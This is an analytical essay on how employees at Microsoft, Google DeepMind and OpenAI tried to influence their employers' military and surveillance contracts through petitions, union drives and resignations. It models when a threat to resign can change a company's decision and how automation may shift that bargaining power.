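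On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partners, reporting on intercepted Palestinian phone calls, identified Microsoft's customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency. Microsoft soon hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

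The Guardian's article was probably the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision to cut off services. Employees had protested for about a year without achieving this, and Microsoft acted within two months of the article. But the journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so staff may have achieved more by talking to reporters than by petitioning executives.

Protesters also occupied Smith's office in late August, and Microsoft dismissed four employees after that and other demonstrations on its campus. It is hard to know whether the protests sped up the decision, because the outside investigation had already begun. Dismissed workers often keep campaigning for years, according to In These Times, but they lose access to colleagues and internal documents.

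Microsoft's change in conduct may not have done much for the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to store them with Amazon. The surveillance probably continued with another supplier.

Google's employees would struggle to repeat this with the Pentagon. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and its business records supported parts of the story. Google has no firm ban and less visibility into classified work, and an employee who leaked evidence of that work could go to prison.

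### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union would give employees a permanent organisation, whereas a petition's organisers have to gather support again for every contract. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping its pledge on weapons and working for the Israeli government. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had resigned over Google's military contracts, spoke to Biddle (2026) about the role of unionisation in dissent, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

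Even a successful union at Google's London office would not automatically have a say over military contracts. If Google chose to recognise the union, the two sides could negotiate about anything. If Google refused, a union with enough support could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a British public body, to order recognition. But such an order would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the union would have no legal right to negotiate about work for the Pentagon, however many researchers joined.

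British law also restricts what a union can strike over. An employer can sue a union that calls a strike unless the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or how the employer assigns duties. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse such work. The House of Lords later cautioned that a union cannot turn any political dispute into a trade dispute just by phrasing its demand as a request for a contract term.

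DeepMind staff would therefore have a stronger case if they went on strike for a personal right to refuse military work than if they struck to end Google's contract. The right would be most useful to engineers whom Google assigns to adapt Gemini for the Pentagon. It would help a researcher who improves Gemini's general reasoning much less, because the Pentagon can benefit from that work without the researcher joining a military project.

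American employees are in an even weaker position. The Alphabet Workers Union has members at Google but no right to bargain for the company's engineers. During the Anthropic dispute, the union joined groups from Amazon and Microsoft in an open letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, so it used the same method as the petitioners.

### Staff who favour military work

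Employees who campaign against a military contract may also face colleagues who want the company to keep it. Barak publicly defended OpenAI's deal, arguing that it had more safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons than the terms Anthropic had rejected, according to Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*. He also thought that people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a supplier always depends to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets a contract. His point about interpretation is fair, but it is also a reason to want clearer wording.

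An OpenAI employee told Gold that many colleagues accept the need to support the government as the United States competes with China and objected mainly to the rush. Others were annoyed that people treated Anthropic as heroic after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years under little scrutiny. Several Google employees were disappointed when the company withdrew from the drone-swarm contest.

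Employees who support classified military work can make a strong case. If American soldiers are going to rely on a language model, these employees want it to be a good one, built by people who care about its failures. They may also feel that a petition against all classified work would let colleagues who don't have to do it take away a job they consider worthwhile. An organiser at Google claimed there was "almost total consensus" at DeepMind against the Pentagon programme. That might be true, but organisers mostly hear from people who agree with them, and employees who support the deal have little reason to say so.

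A personal right to refuse the work would suit both objectors and supporters better than a ban, since objectors could stop and supporters could carry on. But it would not satisfy objectors who want to protect the people the Pentagon might watch or attack. They need the company to refuse or restrict the use, so they have to persuade or outlast their colleagues as well as their executives.

### A letter that chief executives came to support

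In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed.

The difference between 1,100 signatures and 560 does not establish why one appeal moved chief executives and the other did not. The July signers addressed the government and did not ask their own employers to turn down a customer. A slowdown that applied to every company would also harm each of them less than a refusal that sent the customer to a competitor. And executives who already worried about the speed of AI development could agree without admitting that they had given in to staff.

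The letter may have encouraged Amodei, or he might have made the same proposal without it. Either way, it shows that employees can get support more easily for a rule that binds the whole industry. Those who object to surveillance with purchased data could likewise ask Congress to ban it for every agency and supplier. Executives who refuse to give up a contract might still endorse such a law, since it would not give their rivals an advantage. But as of early December, Congress had not passed any of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI.

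### Why organising has become harder

Layoffs and the closure of Google's internal forums have weakened employees' position since Maven. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over that project, told Fortune that technology workers had never organised particularly well, because their employers had usually treated them well. She also said that companies want to move money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to the magazine made a similar point about automation. Engineers who expect their company to need fewer of them soon have more to lose by opposing it.

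Organisers have found ways around the closed forums, but these methods are slow. In February Turner urged colleagues in DeepMind's current-events channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and his message drew more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organising directly through large channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately about a petition. Another drawback is that managers can also see who reacted.

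Competition between suppliers also makes organising harder. By May several others had accepted similar terms, so Google can argue that refusing would achieve nothing and expose it to the risks that Anthropic faced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", according to TAG24. Adding suppliers makes sense for the Pentagon, and each one makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore the next company that refuses.

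Turner had expected most of this before he began his campaign. He reasoned that Google had already ignored one large petition about immigration enforcement and had probably prepared for sit-ins and strikes. He thought Google would not change its position even if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it might if it lost ten people, or perhaps just one, whom it could not easily replace.

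## Resignation and the bargaining power of scarce staff

Turner's belief that one scientist might influence Google where 100 engineers could not is a claim about how much their departures would hurt the company. A threat to resign can change how a customer uses a model only if the company expects the departures to hurt it more than turning the customer down. A company that turns down a government loses the contract and faces whatever the government does in response.

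### When a threat to leave can work

In symbols, the threat works only if

p × L > V + R

where L is the company's loss if the staff leave, p is how much signing raises the chance that they leave, V is the value of the contract, and R is the expected cost of refusing the government. Someone who was going to leave anyway adds nothing to p.

Suppose a contract would earn a company $100 million, and refusing it carries a 10% chance of retaliation that would cost $3 billion. V is then $100 million and R is $300 million, so a threat to quit must carry an expected loss of more than $400 million to stop the deal. If 100 engineers will certainly quit and each costs $2 million to replace, the company loses $200 million and signs anyway. If a chief scientist's exit would cost $2 billion and executives think there is a 25% chance of it, the expected loss is $500 million and they refuse the contract.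 If they put the chance at 15%, the expected loss is only $300 million and they sign.

These numbers are invented, but in reality a single contract also appears to be worth less than the most sought-after researchers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* puts OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

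R is the harder term to overcome. Nobody in government threatened to blacklist Google when it dropped Project Maven in 2018, but by April 2026 its leaders had seen Anthropic threatened with blacklisting. If R were zero in the example, the 100 engineers would win, because $200 million is more than the contract is worth. Protests by equally determined staff can therefore succeed in one decade and fail in the next.

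Executives will also look for a cheaper option than giving up the contract. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google gave some DeepMind staff large retention and equity bonuses to stop them leaving for rivals. A bonus may also keep an employee who objects to the contract, without any change to the contract itself. A threat to resign is therefore strongest when the company knows that money will not persuade the employee to stay.

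### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

The public knows about this campaign mainly from Turner, who describes it in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and at greater length in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. The executives involved may remember things differently.

In January 2026, after federal officers had shot and killed two people during immigration operations, Turner began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, he also tried to stop a military deal.

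Turner placed his hopes in Jeff Dean, who helped lead Google's Gemini project. Dean was Google's 30th employee, and Turner thought losing him would be a disaster for the company. Dean had also personally signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that DeepMind made. Turner reasoned that the pledge meant Dean would have to leave if Google signed an all-lawful-use deal, so Turner did not need to persuade him to adopt a new principle.

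On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch. In late February Turner organised a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal, and says about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. Transformer puts the number at "over 100", which may be an earlier count. The petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, in line with Anthropic's red line. Turner later regretted this because he had given up part of what he wanted before negotiations began.

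Turner also got several senior employees to signal that they would take a stand if Dean did. He expected Pichai to answer a threat with vague promises, so he wrote his framework for government contracts to give Dean something specific to demand. At the lunch on 17 March, he proposed that Dean lead the review body described in the framework. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

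On 1 April Turner took the framework to Hassabis, who referred him to senior policy staff. One of them sent him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed on 27 April, and Turner found out from a Signal group at 11:45 that night. He could no longer bring himself to work, and left on 9 June without another job.

#### Did Dean threaten to leave?

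Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. That inference is weak. Dean could have made the threat and still won no binding limits, if Pichai thought he was bluffing or believed him but feared the government more than losing him.

Dean did leave on 5 August, to found a startup called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. No public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai told staff that Dean wanted "to try something new" and that Google would be a founding investor. Turner quotes a news report saying that Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade the group to stay, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup.

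Turner gives Dean credit for honouring the 2018 pledge, whatever his reason for leaving. This is generous, because Dean stayed for 100 days after the deal, and if nobody connects a resignation to a contract, executives have no reason to fear another resignation when they negotiate the next contract.

Pichai's efforts to keep Dean support Turner's view that Dean had unusual leverage. It is less clear that losing him was a disaster. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Oriol Vinyals, another co-lead of Gemini, left with him, and Shazeer, also a co-lead, had gone to OpenAI in June. Google still released several Gemini 4 models that autumn, and Artificial Analysis ranked one of them first in its October 2026 index. But Google had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean left, so the full effect of losing him may not show until later models.

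### Ten people or one

Turner preferred one irreplaceable person to a group partly because a company can break up a group. He imagined Pichai offering senior people $15 million each to stay. If a few accept, the others no longer know who is still committed, and each doubts that quitting alone would achieve anything.

Suppose ten senior researchers agree to resign if their company signs a contract, and each has a 0.8 probability of holding firm, independently of the others. The probability that all ten do so is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The probability that at least seven do so is much higher:

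C(10,7)(0.8)⁷(0.2)³ + C(10,8)(0.8)⁸(0.2)² + C(10,9)(0.8)⁹(0.2) + (0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

where C(10,7) is the number of ways to choose seven people from ten. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a probability of 0.6, to which retention bonuses might lower it.

| Resignations needed to stop the deal | Chance if each holds firm with probability 0.8 | Chance if each holds firm with probability 0.6 |
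|---|---|---|
| At least 7 of 10 | 88% | 38% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 68% | 17% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 38% | 5% |
| All 10 | 11% | Under 1% |

The result therefore depends mostly on how many resignations the company can absorb. A single person with the same resolve holds firm 80% of the time. A group of ten is far less likely to succeed if all ten must hold firm, but slightly more likely if seven are enough. Turner's bet on Dean made sense if Dean's departure alone would have hurt Google enough. An organiser who has nobody that important should recruit more people than the plan needs.

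People in such a group would not really decide independently. In the extreme case, where all ten copy the first person to decide, they all hold firm 80% of the time and all give way the other 20%. Compared with independent decisions, this greatly improves the plan's chances if it needs everybody and slightly reduces them if it needs seven. It also gives the company a reason to approach that first person before the others. Members could make this approach less effective by leaving signed resignation letters with a lawyer, who would deliver them only if at least seven people had confirmed.

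### Who resigned in 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 7 March. In *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Some reports called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) corrected its article to say that someone else led that division. OpenAI said it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly (2026).

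Her resignation cannot have caused the amendment to OpenAI's contract, because the company had announced the amendment five days earlier. She might have threatened to leave before then, but nobody has reported this.

Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, announced a few days before Kalinowski's resignation that he was leaving for Anthropic. He said that many of the people he most trusted and respected had gone there, according to a news report that Low (2026) reposted. That may have been a comment on the Pentagon deal, but he could have had the same reason to leave without the deal.

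The known resignations at Google all came after it had signed.

| Person | Work at Google | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security | Farewell note on 18 May | The Pentagon deal, and Google's retreat from its carbon goals |
| Alex Turner | AI safety research | Left on 9 June | The Pentagon deal |
| Andreas Kirsch | AI research | October | Too little oversight of military and classified uses |
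| Sofia Liguori | AI for electricity grids | October | Contracts with the American and Israeli militaries |

Mayrhofer wrote in his note that the government had already shown that "any lawful purpose" could include breaches of international law, TechSpot reports. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful enough for classified settings, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Others may have left quietly, since few people want to criticise a former employer in public.

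Google has not announced any change to the contract, so the resignations get the grade "no visible effect". They came too late to affect the signing, and several of these people did work that the Pentagon could easily do without. An engineer who improves electricity grids can make a moral point by leaving, but their departure does not make Gemini worse at military work. The resignations could still affect the contract's renewal if Google's leaders expect more of them.

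### Effects on hiring and retention

Google DeepMind has become worse at keeping researchers, but there is little evidence that the Pentagon deal is the reason. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

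The decline began long before the deal. Current and former staff attributed the recent exits to rivals' pay offers, low morale, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Tighter rules on publishing research may have contributed too. OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract, so people who moved there were probably not trying to avoid military work.

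Anthropic was also hiring successfully before its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2025), a report that year by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse, and eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. In *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, Bobrowsky (2026) wrote in March that the dispute had given Anthropic a "momentary advantage" in hiring. This is plausible, but two senior resignations at OpenAI are not enough to measure it. A better test would compare exits from DeepMind in the months before and after 27 April with exits from companies that signed nothing new that spring.

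Even a small effect on staff could matter to Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites an estimate that defence contracts were perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business. If refusing the Pentagon pleased the staff who work on the other 95%, Amodei lost relatively little in contracts, although the government's retaliation could cost far more.

### OpenAI's months of deliberation

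A company may change its plans because it expects resignations, even if none happen. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would provide ChatGPT to military personnel through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that the decision followed months of deliberation over whether employees would accept it.

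This is the best evidence of anticipatory influence in the 2026 disputes. If the account is right, employees delayed a military deployment without having to sign anything. They may also have affected which product OpenAI supplied. The company accepted "all lawful uses" but provided the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard safeguards, whereas Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. But Albergotti does not attribute this choice to staff, and OpenAI could have chosen the ordinary version because it was quicker to deliver.

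The sources may also have wanted OpenAI to look considerate. Some employees opposed staying out because they thought it would give xAI's Grok an advantage. The months of deliberation could reflect disagreement among staff as much as leaders' fear of a revolt.

Any caution was gone eighteen days later, when OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks after negotiating a framework in about a day. Its leaders may have concluded from the quiet reaction to GenAI.mil that staff would tolerate more. Employees who dislike a small first deployment therefore have a reason to say so, even if they would not resign over it.

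### Leaving or staying

An employee who has failed to stop a contract can resign or keep trying to influence the company from inside. Turner makes a strong case for resigning. He considers the April deal the clearest test Google's objectors will ever face, and says that having a say inside the company did not get them a single binding provision. He argues that when people who have pledged never to support autonomous weapons stay anyway, every future negotiator learns to ignore such pledges.

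Resigning also makes it easier for employees to speak publicly. Kirsch wrote after resigning that staff are afraid to discuss military uses because their contracts forbid them to criticise the company publicly (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Turner's detailed account of the campaign appeared only after he had left.

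But Turner's claim that a seat at the table is worthless goes too far. He acknowledges that Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, which people inside the company had to conduct. Liguori considered quitting but stayed another year to help organise a union and a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She now thinks staff should have gone on strike, which only current employees can do.

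Resignations also leave fewer objectors on staff. Suppose 30 of the 100 researchers on a team object to military work. If 20 of them leave and the company hires 20 people who knew about the contract when they applied, about 10% of the team still object. The next petition will have fewer signatures and give executives less reason to worry. Objectors who move to Anthropic may strengthen its resolve, but the Pentagon has stopped buying from Anthropic, so they will have no influence on the models that officers use.

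How much influence an objector gives up by leaving depends on the job. Someone who tests the military version of a model, reviews contracts or maintains its filters can still affect how the customer uses it, and might be replaced by someone less concerned. Someone who works on an unrelated product gives up less. But nobody has to keep doing work they think is seriously wrong for the sake of future influence, and Turner's experience suggests that many people couldn't.

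Employees who threaten to resign have the most bargaining power if they do it before the company signs a contract and name a specific change that would make them stay. Google's secrecy made this difficult, but employees can get around secrecy by telling their managers in advance which contract terms would make them leave. Dean's 2018 pledge could have worked this way, but only if Google's leaders had believed he would act on it.

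### Whether automation weakens staff leverage

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. If a model can take over much of an engineer's work, the company loses less when the engineer quits, which lowers L and the value of the threat. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May thought that automation was already making protests harder.

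#### Refusal as a check on power

The bargaining power of staff also matters outside AI companies. Governments and armies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those orders sometimes fail because enough people refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because leaders would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials they could replace with AI systems.

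A defence analyst who had to rank 4,000 people by hand, for example, would need a team, and anyone on it might object or report the work to an inspector general. With a model, the analyst can do it alone. The engineers who built the model are then some of the few people left who could refuse, and automation is weakening their bargaining power too.

Human refusal was never a reliable check, however, because most people obey most orders and those who refuse are not always right. Google still depended heavily on its researchers in April 2026, yet very few of them resigned over its deal. The Pentagon could also argue that a supplier's engineers should not have more power than soldiers, who have no general right to refuse lawful orders, although engineers, unlike soldiers, are free to quit.

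#### The continued bidding for researchers

AI companies are still competing fiercely for staff. According to Zeki, the number of research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind since 2022. These are averages over several years and could hide a recent slowdown, but they suggest that the companies still need researchers.

Axios reported in June that AI companies are racing to automate research but still place extraordinary value on the very few people who know how to direct it. These people have run enormous experiments, and they choose which ideas to pursue and attract other scientists. Automation may make them more valuable for a while, because each of their decisions now directs far more work.

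Bargaining power is therefore probably shifting from ordinary employees to the few who are hardest to replace. In the earlier example, suppose automation cuts the cost of losing an ordinary engineer from $2 million to $500,000 and raises the cost of losing the chief scientist from $2 billion to $4 billion. The 100 engineers now threaten a loss of only $50 million, so they could not stop the $100 million contract even if the government did nothing. The chief scientist can stop it despite the government if executives think the chance of a resignation is above 10%.

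Concentrating bargaining power in a few researchers makes coordination easier, but it leaves the decision to people who may not want to use that power. The most valuable researchers tend to be rich, close to the chief executive and excited about the work. Axios also reports that many in the industry expect only a short window before models start improving on their own. Researchers who believe this have a strong reason to stay where the most important work is being done. After that window, even they may be replaceable.

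Staff who still have leverage would do better to use it to secure changes that will last after they lose it. A promise to drop one customer can lapse with the next contract. Turner now argues for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that executives cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually for legislation, because he no longer trusts people with strong principles to stick to them when it matters.
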